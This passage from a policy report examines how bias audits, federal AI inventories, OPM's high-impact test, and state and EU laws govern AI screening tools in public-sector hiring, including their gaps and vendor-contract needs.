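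Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far missing data could move the published ratios. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom *s* advanced, and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between

s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x).

Group B's selection rate is therefore between 100 / 600 and 300 / 600, or 16.7% and 50%. Dividing by group A's 30% gives a ratio between 0.56 and 1.67, a range too wide to be much use. Among the audits that disclosed how many applicants were unknown, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 by this method. The figure fell to 28% when the researchers assumed instead that the unknown applicants were split among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones.

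The rule requires auditors to publish how many applicants are in an unknown category, but not how many of them advanced. Publishing that second number would narrow the range considerably. If 40 of the 200 had advanced, B's rate would be between 100 / 560 and 140 / 440, and the ratio of B's rate to A's would be between 0.60 and 1.06, with A's rate held at 30%. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors calculate results for the unknown applicants for this reason.

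When an applicant's race or sex is missing from the data, DCWP forbids auditors to guess it from a name or other details. The ban is defensible because such guesses are often wrong, but it leaves the results uncertain, and most auditors have ignored that uncertainty instead of publishing it.

### Null compliance

In a 2024 study that Gerchick and colleagues summarise, Wright and colleagues made the first systematic search for audits and found only 13 different audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports, 96% were above 0.8. An employer without a posted audit might be breaking the law, might not use an automated tool, or might have decided that its tool does not meet the definition. An outsider can't tell which, so Wright and colleagues called the situation "null compliance".

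The later search found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, though much of that software may not score or rank applicants.

Employers also have a reason to read the law narrowly. A published ratio of 0.7 could help a rejected applicant with the first step of a disparate-impact claim, while an employer that decides its tool isn't covered publishes nothing and risks a modest fine. Published audits therefore probably show better results than audits of all the tools in use would.

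### The comptroller's audit and enforcement since

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had checked 32 companies with published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases, involving issues such as audit quality, the auditor's independence and how the company had posted its results.

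These companies had at least published something. To find those that had published nothing, DCWP relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Both work for DCI Consulting Group, which conducts bias audits under the law and so has an interest in stricter enforcement. Their account of the main finding agrees with DLA Piper's.

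The failure has a fairly ordinary explanation. Six months earlier, Mayuga had told the Council that DCWP was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and that the previous administration had given it no new resources for the law. She also said it had received few complaints, but that is weak evidence of compliance if most callers can't get through.

DCWP accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints, review bias audits more thoroughly and monitor the annual deadline. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to search for unreported violations, or to investigate all the potential violations the auditors had found.

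Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in early 2026, and the mayor has increased its budget and staff. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, predicts more aggressive investigations and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that Levine wants to use existing laws against AI companies.

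There is little sign yet that this has reached Local Law 144. In August 2026, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, its main page on the law, still offered only the 2023 rule and guidance and listed no penalties. Timko and Schmidt describe past enforcement actions as rare, so there may have been some that are not listed there. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees, but the study does not change what employers must publish.

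Local Law 144 defines the groups in a bias audit as the categories that employers are "required" to report on the federal EEO-1, which the EEOC voted to end in December 2026. An employer could argue that no required categories remain. That argument may well fail, since the Council plainly wanted audits by race and sex. The city could prevent it by listing the categories in its own law.

### What the law has made public

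Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* describes Local Law 144 as one of the first laws in the world to require independent bias audits of algorithms. Before it, outsiders generally needed the vendor's goodwill or a lawsuit to get a commercial hiring tool's selection rates. A common dataset now contains at least 116 audits. More than half of them report an impact ratio below 0.8, so employers have published some unflattering results.

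Researchers could spot the law's failures, such as duplicated results, impossible ratios and randomly generated scores, only because it required employers to post their audits. Gerchick and colleagues want future laws to add a central public collection of audits, machine-readable files and results at the pass marks that employers actually use.

A public agency can do most of this without waiting for a law. It already keeps application records and usually hires under published announcements, so it could report the rates for each announcement instead of pooling them. For each announcement, it should give the pass mark, the model version and prompt, the number of applicants in every group, and how many applicants whose group is unknown advanced. If a group is very small, the agency may have to combine announcements to protect applicants' privacy, and it should then say which ones it combined.

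## Government records of use, and the US federal safeguards

The US government publishes a yearly list of its AI uses, which covers far more organisations than New York's audits but contains no selection rates. Each agency decides for itself whether a hiring tool is risky enough to need the government's special safeguards.

### What the inventories disclose

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how federal agencies are run, collects the list. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), each agency reports the AI it is developing, piloting or operating, or has recently retired, then posts a public version on its website. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt.

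FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that federal agencies disclosed about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, nearly 70% more than the year before. Part of the increase came from fuller reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425 largely because it began to list research projects. Most uses across the government were still in development or being piloted. Administrative functions were the second most common type after science, but FedScoop's breakdown doesn't count hiring tools separately, and agencies left the category blank for many entries, so these totals don't show how many agencies screen applicants with a language model.

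The reporting rules can also hide hiring uses. An agency may report certain common commercial uses of AI together, and OMB's list of these includes transcribing or summarising a virtual interview. A department that used AI to transcribe all its job interviews could disclose this in a single line, unless it had classified the use as high-impact, the government's label for AI that needs extra safeguards.

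Agencies answer questions about testing, monitoring and appeals only for high-impact uses that are fully deployed. Most of these questions are multiple choice, and none requires a selection rate or the result of a bias test. A rejected applicant might therefore learn that the agency had tested its tool, but not the results.

Public entries can also be late. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had listed a translation tool as not yet deployed. Its updated inventory gave a start date of June 2025. FedScoop reports that the department had used the tool in immigration interviews for a full year before the public could learn of it.

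### Tools in use, plans and the Tech Force interviews

The strongest evidence of actual use is for AI tools that help agencies write job descriptions and classify jobs but don't evaluate applicants. OPM has extended USA Class, which helps write job descriptions, to every agency that uses USA Staffing, the government's system for processing applications. Government Executive's *OPM memo pushes agencies to speed up hiring with AI* reports that a General Services Administration official said AI helps the agency's staff classify jobs quickly.

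OPM also plans new features for USA Staffing, the USAJOBS website and its assessment platform, USA Hire. Adam Starr, OPM's chief information officer, lists better search, plainer job titles and descriptions, and other tools to help people find federal jobs in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*. None of the listed features scores applicants, although a search tool could affect who applies.

The Tech Force, a programme OPM launched in December 2025 to bring technology workers into government for two years, comes closer to using a screening model. OPM assesses the applicants and puts those who qualify on a shared list from which agencies can hire (Federal News Network, *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative*, 2025).

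In early September 2026, CBS News' *AI interviews rolling out for some federal government hires, sources say* reported that AI agents would start interviewing Tech Force applicants within days on the CodeSignal platform. The agents would ask standard questions, then record and summarise the answers for hiring managers to evaluate. CBS relied on unnamed officials, and OPM did not immediately comment. In November, FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* reported that about 500 engineers had started work, half the goal for the first group, but did not mention the interviews. Neither article reports how many people the AI has interviewed or how they fared.

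Under the plan that CBS describes, managers would evaluate applicants, but they might still rely on a summary whose evaluative parts are biased, as happened with the synthetic résumés described earlier. An applicant who fails to get onto the shared list would also lose the chance of a Tech Force job at every agency that hires from it. Because each agency sees only the people on the list, OPM would have to calculate the selection rates for the interview stage.

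CodeSignal also supplies the programme's technical tests. CodeSignal reports in *How OPM is replacing self-reported skills with technical skill assessments* that about 80% of those who passed its test then passed a screening interview, and that about 55% of these passed a technical interview. So roughly 44% (0.80 × 0.55) of the people who passed the test reached hiring managers. These are the vendor's own figures, and they leave out everyone who failed the test. OPM could find out whether the test works by also interviewing a random sample of people who failed.

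### The OMB rules for high-impact AI

The main federal safeguards come from an April 2025 memorandum by OMB's director, Russell Vought, M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). It defines AI as high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with legal, material, binding or significant effects on certain interests, including access to employment. Hiring decisions clearly have such effects, so a hiring tool's classification usually depends on whether its output is "a principal basis" for those decisions.

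The memorandum also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including pre-employment screening, hiring and promotion. An agency can rebut the presumption by submitting written reasons to its chief AI officer, who may reopen the question at any time. But the list covers only AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision, and whether the AI does so is the point in dispute. The presumption therefore does little more than require the agency to write down its reasoning.

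For high-impact AI, an agency must follow seven minimum practices:

| Practice | What it means for a screening model |
|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Test under conditions that reflect real use and plan how to reduce the risks |
| Impact assessment | Document the purpose, data, costs and effects on civil rights; have someone outside the development team review it |
| Monitoring | Look for changes in the system or its use, and for possible violations of civil rights law |
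| Training | Teach officials how to interpret and act on this system's output |
| Human oversight | Make someone accountable, with a fail-safe where practicable |
| Appeals | Offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate |

An agency that can't inspect a vendor's model may test it by submitting queries and studying the answers. Matched-application experiments work this way, so an agency can run one on almost any commercial product. But Vought doesn't require that or any other particular test, so an agency could comply without calculating an impact ratio or checking whether scores predict performance. The seven practices also don't include telling applicants that a model evaluated them, and applicants who don't know this are unlikely to appeal on those grounds.

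Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the tool. FedScoop reports that around the deadline, several agencies added detail to their inventories, and some removed the high-impact label from certain uses.

The memorandum exempts pilots of limited scale and duration from the minimum practices if the chief AI officer approves them. People must be able to opt out where possible, and the agency must still apply the practices where practicable. CBS calls the Tech Force interviews a pilot, so OPM might rely on this exemption, but interviewing every applicant to a programme that wants 1,000 engineers would be hard to describe as "limited scale".

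The chief AI officer can also waive a practice, but only with a written finding, based on a risk assessment of that system, that the practice would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. Slow hiring would be a weak reason to waive testing, since an agency can test a tool before launch without delaying any hire. The officer must renew each waiver annually, and the agency must publish a summary of it.

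Deciding that a tool isn't high-impact attracts less attention than issuing a waiver. Vought told agencies to publish summaries of both these decisions and their waivers, but OMB's instructions for 2025 set a deadline only for the waiver summaries. In that year's inventory, agencies labelled 445 uses high-impact, according to Government Executive (2026). They listed another 110 as uses they had presumed to be high-impact but then decided were not.

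### OPM's reading, use by use

OPM thought agencies were applying the high-impact label too widely. Starr writes that many treated any AI in hiring as high-impact, partly because a personnel officer who tries a new tool risks being blamed if it goes wrong, while other people get the benefits. Caution also has a drawback, since the average federal hire takes 87 days and good applicants may accept other jobs while they wait.

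In his memo of 27 August 2026, Kupor explained when OPM considers common uses of AI high-impact. Its general principle is that AI output is not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the evidence and that review supplies the justification. OPM consulted OMB, but these are OPM's views and not OMB rulings. If the memo conflicts with Vought's, Vought's prevails.

| Use of AI | Generally not high-impact if | High-impact if |
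|---|---|---|
| Drafting crediting plans and interview questions | Officials validate the draft against the job's actual duties before use | Nobody performs and documents that validation |
| Checking minimum qualifications | An official reads the whole file and decides from it | Officials approve the output without reviewing the file |
| Proposing rejections, or explaining why a candidate fits the job | The official records an independent conclusion that cites the application | The official's reason merely restates the AI's |
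| Scoring and ranking | An official can trace each score to the crediting plan and the applicant's answers | Nobody can trace or review how the AI reached the score |

For minimum qualifications, the official must be able to reach the same result from the source documents alone. The agency must also check the tool's accuracy on a sample of cases, especially rejections. It should sample acceptances too, since Futurism reported that a tool at Immigration and Customs Enforcement mistook recruits for experienced police because their résumés contained the word "officer".

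By the earlier estimate, meeting these conditions would take about 117 hours for the 1,400 applications in the benefits examiner example. An auditor can easily check the software's logs to see how long the official took. If the official decided all the applications in six hours, that would be about 15 seconds each, which is too little time to read a two-page résumé and its supporting documents. Under OPM's test, the agency would then have to treat the tool as high-impact.

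Scoring is the hardest use to fit into OPM's test. The official has to confirm that the applicant's score follows from the crediting plan. Suppose the plan gives 20 points for two years of casework, 10 for a certificate and 5 for a second language. A model could mark which of these an applicant has and quote the evidence, and ordinary software could add up the points. An official who finds the casework and the language, but no certificate, can confirm that the score should be 25.

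Now suppose the model reads the file and returns a score of 82 out of 100 with a paragraph of reasons. The official can check whether the reasons are true but not whether they justify an 82, and another run might produce 78. The stated reasons may not explain the score, as Karvonen and Marks found with Claude Sonnet 4. Under OPM's terms, this second design should usually count as high-impact, even if an official certifies every score.

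OPM lets officials review "in summary form" how the AI reached a score. This leaves a gap, because if the same model writes the summary, the official may be checking the model against its own account.

OPM also considers it acceptable to use AI to analyse completed hiring, including to look for adverse impact. It gave this advice in a memo issued less than a month after it removed the Uniform Guidelines from its own rules. Agencies therefore have OPM's approval to calculate selection rates, but OPM doesn't tell them to do so in the memo.

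### What still applies to every tool

Even if a tool is not high-impact, the agency must base its selection criteria on a job analysis and validate them under a federal regulation, 5 CFR 300.103. Kupor also tells agencies to verify, before deployment and periodically afterwards, that:

- the tool applies veterans' preference correctly;
- applicants with disabilities can use it and get reasonable accommodation;
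- staff process applicants' data only in authorised tools with privacy protections;
- records allow someone to audit each hiring action;
- applicants can ask the agency to reconsider a finding that they are ineligible.

An AI interview would need particular care over accessibility. A voice agent might cut off a person who stammers, and a deaf applicant would need an alternative. CBS reports that CodeSignal offers text-based interviews, but the agency would have to check that applicants can easily get one and that the format doesn't lower their scores.

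Auditors need to test how veterans' preference is applied in the Tech Force too. FedScoop reported that Pete Waterman, who directs a federal cloud-security programme, wrote in August that the preference had made it hard to hire through the Tech Force. Officials under pressure to fill technical posts may be tempted to give a low interview score more weight than the rules allow.

The right to reconsideration is narrower than the appeals practice for high-impact AI. It covers findings of ineligibility, so it may not help an eligible applicant whose low score keeps them off the referral list. Kupor also notes that the memo creates no new rights enforceable in court.

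Nothing on this list requires an agency to test for racial or gender bias. Title VII still forbids discrimination, but an agency that decides its tool isn't high-impact is exempt from testing, an impact assessment and monitoring for civil rights violations, the requirements most likely to reveal bias before someone sues.

### Whether independent review is enough

Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the civil liberties group the Center for Democracy and Technology, welcomed the memo's clear instructions but objected that a tool can strongly influence an outcome without counting as high-impact. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), Anex-Ries calls AI that helps evaluate individual applicants the "most striking example". Such a tool can summarise and recommend candidates, which will probably affect who gets the job, yet the agency may not have to apply the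 minimum practices.

Part of the dispute is about the word "a" in M-25-21's phrase "a principal basis", which suggests that a decision can have more than one. Just Security made this argument about an earlier federal test that used the same phrase, and concluded that the AI need only be an important factor. On that reading, an applicant's file and the model's score could both be principal bases for a rejection. OPM's reading works only if the official's review of the file reduces the score to a minor role.

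OPM also relies on the idea that the evidence justifies the decision, but evidence can justify a decision even when the AI caused it. How much this matters depends on whether the file allows more than one reasonable answer. Two invented applicants for the benefits examiner job show the difference.

The first applicant needs 12 months of casework. The model finds a ten-month full-time job, cites the page and proposes a rejection. The official reads the whole file and finds an eight-month half-time casework post. The agency's rule counts half-time work at half value, so the official adds four months, records 14 months and accepts the applicant. If the second post hadn't existed, the official would have rejected the applicant whether or not the agency used the model. The dates and the rule determine the result, so OPM is right that the model's output is not a principal basis for it.

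The second applicant meets the minimum qualifications and is competing for the last place on the referral list. The crediting plan awards up to 20 points for the "quality" of casework. The model gives this applicant 16 points and a rival 17. The official reads both files carefully, finds evidence for both scores and certifies them. But the official would also have certified the scores if they had been swapped, because the files support either order. The model's scores therefore determined who got the place, even though the record contains an independent reason that cites real evidence.

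The Center for Democracy and Technology's objection holds in this second case. OPM's own conditions support it, because they require that the official would reach the same result from the source documents alone, and here nobody can be confident of that. The agency could easily overlook the problem, because the paperwork looks as good as in the first case. Officials are also likely to follow the model when candidates are close, as most participants did in Wilson and colleagues' experiment.

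Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, would prefer to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. She told FedScoop that this question is easier to answer. However, it would cover a great many tools, including a search tool that highlights the word "casework" in a résumé, and an impact assessment for every such tool would be excessive. A reasonable compromise would be to accept OPM's argument for checks with a definite answer, such as dates and licences, and to treat any model that scores or ranks applicants on a matter of judgement as high-impact. Both OPM and Anex-Ries point out that agencies can still use a tool labelled high-impact, so applying the label too often would mostly add testing and paperwork.

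OPM's approach is also partly circular. An agency needs evidence that its officials review applications independently, but once it decides that they do, it no longer has to do most of the testing that would provide that evidence. Under OPM's model wording, the agency should revisit the decision if tests or audits show that the review isn't working, but this safeguard depends on someone running those tests or audits.

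The agency could quickly test the officials' review by planting errors, as described earlier. It could show them 100 scores for last year's applications, 50 of them altered by enough to change who makes the list. If the officials certified 48 of the unaltered scores and 45 of the altered ones, they would be accepting almost any score they saw. The agency should then treat the tool as high-impact, however detailed the officials' written reasons are.

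## State and European requirements for public employers

A US federal agency can avoid most testing of a hiring tool by deciding that the tool isn't high-impact. Some state and European laws, by contrast, apply to public employers no matter how much human review those employers add. The laws of Illinois, California, New Jersey, Colorado and the European Union ban discriminatory results, or require notices, human review or a written assessment. Unlike New York City's Local Law 144, they don't require employers to calculate impact ratios.

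### Bans on discriminatory results

Illinois covers public employers most plainly. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0804* (HB 3773), "employer" includes the state and every unit of local government, however few people it employs. Since 1 January 2026, it has been a civil rights violation for an employer to use AI that has the effect of discriminating on a protected ground, or to use zip codes as a proxy for one. Employers must also give notice that they are using AI, according to LegiScan's *Comments*. The ban covers recruitment and hiring but refers to "employees", so a cautious agency would notify applicants too.

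Because liability under the law depends on effects, an applicant doesn't have to prove intent. But the law doesn't require employers to check for those effects or specify how large a gap counts. An Illinois agency with the 0.75 impact ratio from the benefits examiner example might not discover the disparity until someone complained. The clause also includes no defence for job-related criteria. Courts may well infer one from older discrimination law, so evidence of validity would still be useful. According to BillTrack50, the law directs the state's Department of Human Rights to write rules. Applicants can complain to that department and may later go to court.

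The zip code ban is easier to comply with, because an agency can remove addresses before the model reads the file and have ordinary software check any residency requirement.

California's Civil Rights Council took a similar approach in regulations effective 1 October 2025. They apply under the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act, which covers the state, its subdivisions and its cities. An employer may not use an automated system that discriminates on a protected ground. The regulations don't require testing, but they make evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a claim or a defence. The quality, scope and date of the tests matter, as does the employer's response to the results. A two-year-old test of a different prompt would therefore help an agency very little, and if an agency ignored a gap that its test found, that test could help the applicant.

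California employers must also keep the system's data for four years. The state's Civil Rights Department investigates complaints, and applicants can sue after getting a right-to-sue notice. The state's privacy regulator has separate rules on automated decisions, which take effect on 1 January 2027. They apply only to businesses above certain thresholds for revenue or data use (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*), so a city's personnel office does not have to follow them.

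New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights adopted a general rule on disparate impact in December 2025, under a state law that also covers state and local government. The rule follows much the same three steps as Title VII. The second step requires the employer to show that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest. The rule covers automated hiring tools, and applicants can take a claim to the Division or to state court.

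The federal retreat from disparate impact leaves all three state laws in force, though not against federal agencies.

### What Colorado dropped

Colorado passed a much more demanding law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, in May 2026, and its duties apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027. The table compares an employer's duties under the new law with those under the old one, as summarised in the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

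| Employer's duty | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Yes | No |
| Risk-management programme | Yes | No |
| Impact assessment | Yes | No |
| Annual review for discrimination | Yes | No |
| Public statement about the systems in use | Yes | No |
| Report discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days of finding it | Yes | No |
| Notice to applicants | Yes | Yes |
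| Chance to correct personal data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review of a rejection | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |

Colorado's annual review was the closest requirement to a bias audit. Without it, an employer has to tell each rejected applicant about the model but doesn't have to check whether the model rejects one group more often than another. The employer can still be liable for such a disparity under the state's anti-discrimination law, even if it never checked for one.

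The new law gives individuals more than the federal rules do. Within 30 days of a rejection, the employer must describe the tool's role and explain how to ask for more information, correct errors and request a review. In the benefits examiner example, the employer would send 1,010 notices. If one in ten of those applicants asked for a review, at five minutes each, the reviews would take about eight hours, compared with 117 hours to read every file. But the applicants who ask may not be the ones the model got wrong.

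The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, would require the notice to give specific reasons, and citing "internal standards or policies" would not be enough. If a score contributed to the rejection, the employer would have to disclose the score and the personal data behind it. The law lets an applicant correct a wrong employment date, but not the score. The notice also can't reveal a gap between groups, because it doesn't show the applicant how the model scored anyone else.

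Under Colorado's draft rules, an employer that can't explain how the AI influenced the decision would not comply, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado releases proposed rulebook for AI assisted hiring and employment decisions*. Even an honest employer could find this explanation hard to write. As with OPM's test, a points total that follows a crediting plan is much easier to explain than an LLM's overall score.

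### Whether Colorado's law reaches public agencies

The law applies to a "deployer", defined as "a person doing business in Colorado" that uses a covered tool. The definition doesn't mention public agencies, and a state department doesn't do business in the ordinary sense.

Other parts of the law suggest that the legislature expected it to cover at least some government bodies. It applies to decisions about "essential government services and public benefits", and government bodies make most of those decisions. Its special provisions for education refer to a "district complaint or appeal process", which makes little sense unless a school district can be a deployer. In the legislature's fiscal note, *SB 26-189*, Armstrong and Vivek (2026) also wrote that staff in the governor's office might have extra work making sure state agencies comply. However, the law borrows its definition of "employer"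 from the state's wage law, which exempts state and local government, though the new law barely uses the term. A Colorado agency should probably plan to comply, but a court could decide that the law doesn't cover it.

Enforcement is weaker than the list of duties suggests. Only the attorney general, whose office also represents state agencies, can bring a case. Penalties run up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, an employer gets 60 days to fix a violation that the attorney general considers fixable, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

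The AI company xAI also challenged the 2024 law in court. On 27 April 2026, a federal court ordered the attorney general not to begin enforcing it, or any law amending it, until the state finishes its rules and the court issues a ruling in the case. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported in October that enforcement was still on hold. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* gives 1 January 2027 as the deadline for the rules.

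### When a score counts as influence

Colorado's duties apply only if the tool "materially influences" the decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking applicants. A tool that only summarises or organises information for human review is exempt, which leaves a gap because summaries can also be biased.

A revised draft of the rules, dated 6 October, would presume that a tool's output materially influenced a decision if the output concerns the applicant, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it is consistent with the outcome. An employer could rebut the presumption with evidence such as an independent review of substantial information. Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that this confuses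 correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who independently reaches the same answer as the tool would trigger the presumption merely by agreeing with it.

Crenshaw is right that an official's agreement with the score doesn't prove that the score influenced the decision. But the employer has the logs and the applicant doesn't, so it seems reasonable to make the employer produce them. An official who records a decision before seeing the score would have good evidence that the decision was independent. OPM's memo also depends on independent review, but the agency itself decides whether its review qualifies.

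### Disclosure in New York State and Connecticut

New York State regulates its own agencies directly through the Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government Act, which the governor signed in December 2024. The act originally required human review and impact assessments that included testing for bias, but the legislature amended it early in 2025. For hiring, the amended act mainly requires disclosure. State agencies must publish lists of the automated employment decision tools they use, and the state's technology office keeps an inventory of AI systems. The act does not cover city and county governments. As with the federal inventory, applicants can learn from these lists that a tool exists, but not how often it rejects people.

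Connecticut's SB 5, also called the CART Act, began to apply on 1 October 2026. According to Mills, it requires employers to disclose whether AI was involved in layoffs when they give the notice that the federal WARN Act requires before mass layoffs. The WARN Act generally doesn't cover governments that provide ordinary public services, so few public employers will have to make that disclosure.

### Recruitment under the EU AI Act

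The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI for recruitment as high-risk, whether the employer is public or private. This includes software that filters applications or evaluates candidates. A vendor can claim an exemption for a tool that performs only a narrow or preparatory task, but not for one that profiles people. Profiling includes using personal data to evaluate someone's likely performance at work, which a model that scores résumés almost certainly does. Unlike under OPM's memo, an official's review of the file doesn't remove the high-risk label.

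Most of the technical duties fall on the "provider", usually the vendor. It must:

- use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and examine them for possible biases;
- build in automatic logging;
- design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it, and are aware of the tendency to over-rely on it;
- give users instructions that cover the system's accuracy and known limits;
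- register the system in an EU database.

Providers of recruitment tools assess their own compliance and don't need an outside auditor. New York City's law has faults, but it does require an independent auditor.

The employer is the "deployer" and must assign trained people with the authority to oversee the system, monitor how it works, keep any logs it controls for at least six months, and tell applicants it is using the system. A public employer must also register its use of the system, and may not use one that the provider should have registered but didn't.

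Before first use, a public body must also carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment. It describes how, when and how often the body will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what specific harms they might suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what happens if something goes wrong, including how applicants can complain. The body sends the results to the national regulator and puts a summary in the EU database, so a rejected applicant could read much more than a US federal inventory entry contains. However, the assessment doesn't have to include selection rates. An agency could write that the model might disadvantage older women and describe its complaints procedure without ever measuring whether the model disadvantages them.

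An agency that builds its own screening tool may take on far more work than one that buys a finished product. If it configures a general-purpose model to score applicants, it changes the model's intended purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It then has to meet the vendor's duties as well as its own, even if it is a personnel office that only wrote a prompt for a subscription chatbot.

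These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved them to 2 December 2027. Systems for public authorities that are already in use by then have until 2 August 2030, unless their design changes significantly first. Vendors often release new versions of their LLMs, so which date applies could depend on whether a new version counts as a significant change. A separate ban, in force since February 2025, prohibits employers from using AI to infer people's emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission interprets this ban as covering job interviews.

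National market surveillance authorities enforce the duties for high-risk systems. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can demand a system's documentation and ask for technical testing if the documentation is insufficient. Each member state decides to what extent its own public authorities can be fined.

### Using sensitive data to look for bias

Auditors need data on applicants' ethnicity to compare selection rates, but EU data protection law generally forbids employers from processing it. The AI Act makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias in high-risk systems. As adopted in 2024, the exception covered only providers. The 2026 amendment extended it to deployers, including public employers, who have the real applicants.

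The organisation may use these data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot serve the same purpose. It must limit access and reuse, must not pass the data to others, must document why it needs them, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

The first of those conditions gives agencies a reason to use matched-application experiments, which can use invented identities instead of data on real people's ethnicity. An agency would have a good case for using the exception when it needs to find out something those experiments can't show, such as whether a requirement in the crediting plan excludes more applicants from one ethnic group. Sex and age are not in the specially protected category, so comparing men and women doesn't require the exception, though ordinary data protection law still applies.

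The exception lets an agency use the data but doesn't require anyone to supply them. If many applicants leave the question blank, European audits will have the same wide margins of uncertainty as New York City's.

### What an agency needs in the contract

An agency can't do much of this with a purchased model unless the vendor cooperates. Some of the laws help a little, but the agency will have to get most of what it needs through the contract, and it has the most bargaining power before it signs.

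To test a vendor's system, an agency needs a test copy with the same model, prompt and settings as the live system, and the right to submit altered and invented applications and publish what it finds. An agency that leaves test volume out of the price negotiation may find later that it can't afford an audit. By the earlier estimate, an agency that advances 5% of applicants might need about 3,100 matched pairs, or 6,200 applications. If a vendor charged $2 for each application scored, the test would cost $12,400, while scoring the 1,400 real applicants would cost $2,800.

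The agency also needs the logs, which should record the model version, prompt and pass mark behind each score, the text the model received, and what the official did next. The contract should let the agency export the logs in a usable format and keep them after the contract ends. The minimum legal retention period is six months in the EU, three years for compliance records in Colorado and four years in California, so a California city that accepted a vendor's six-month default would break the state's rule.

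Version changes are harder to control. Colorado requires developers to notify deployers of material updates, including changes to model parameters and default settings, but only "within a reasonable time", which could be after the change. The developer may give this notice through public release notes if it tells each deployer about them. An agency needs advance notice and the right to stay on the old version until a hiring round closes. Otherwise, two people who apply for the same job in the same week could face different standards. The difference can be large, as Karvonen and Marks found when they gave two Claude models the same prompt.

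Old model versions can also become unavailable, as GPT-3.5 did before Keita and colleagues had finished their tests. An agency that is sued two years after a decision may be unable to rerun the model that made it, and a vendor that rents its model from another company may be unable to promise that the model will still be available. An agency can avoid this problem by storing a copy of an open-weight model, if it has the staff to run it.

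Many hiring products are built on another company's LLM, so the vendor may know little about the model. Colorado's August draft would require such a vendor to obtain the original developer's documentation, as far as possible, and pass it on. Ogletree (2026) reports that the attorney general also asked for comments on how to divide responsibilities when a vendor operates the tool. But a developer owes documentation only if someone marketed, configured, sold or licensed the tool for consequential decisions. An agency that adapts a general-purpose model itself may therefore get very little documentation from the developer.

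A vendor's promise to pay for discrimination claims is a poor substitute for logs and test results. Colorado voids contract terms that protect a developer or deployer from liability for its own discriminatory acts, and Holland & Knight (2026) recommends reviewing AI vendor contracts immediately in response. Courts there will divide fault between the vendor and the employer. Without logs and test results, an agency would struggle to show that the fault lay with the model rather than with the agency's own prompt or pass mark.

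For these terms, European public buyers can use model clauses for buying high-risk AI, published by a group that the European Commission supports. The clauses are voluntary, so an agency still has to insist on including them in its contract.

| Jurisdiction | Are public employers covered? | Main duty in hiring | Applies from | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Yes, state and local | No discriminatory effect from AI; notice | 1 January 2026 | Department of Human Rights; applicants |
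| California | Yes, state and local | No discrimination by automated systems; four-year records | 1 October 2025 | Civil Rights Department; applicants |
| New Jersey | Yes, state and local | No unjustified disparate impact | December 2025 | Division on Civil Rights; applicants |
| Colorado | Probably, but the text is unclear | Notice, explanation, correction, human review | 1 January 2027; enforcement on hold as of October 2026 | Attorney general only |
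| New York State | State agencies only | Published list of hiring tools | 2025 | State technology office keeps the AI inventory |
| Connecticut | Rarely, for the layoff duty | None from the layoff duty, which requires disclosure of AI's role in mass layoffs | 1 October 2026 | Unclear for public employers |
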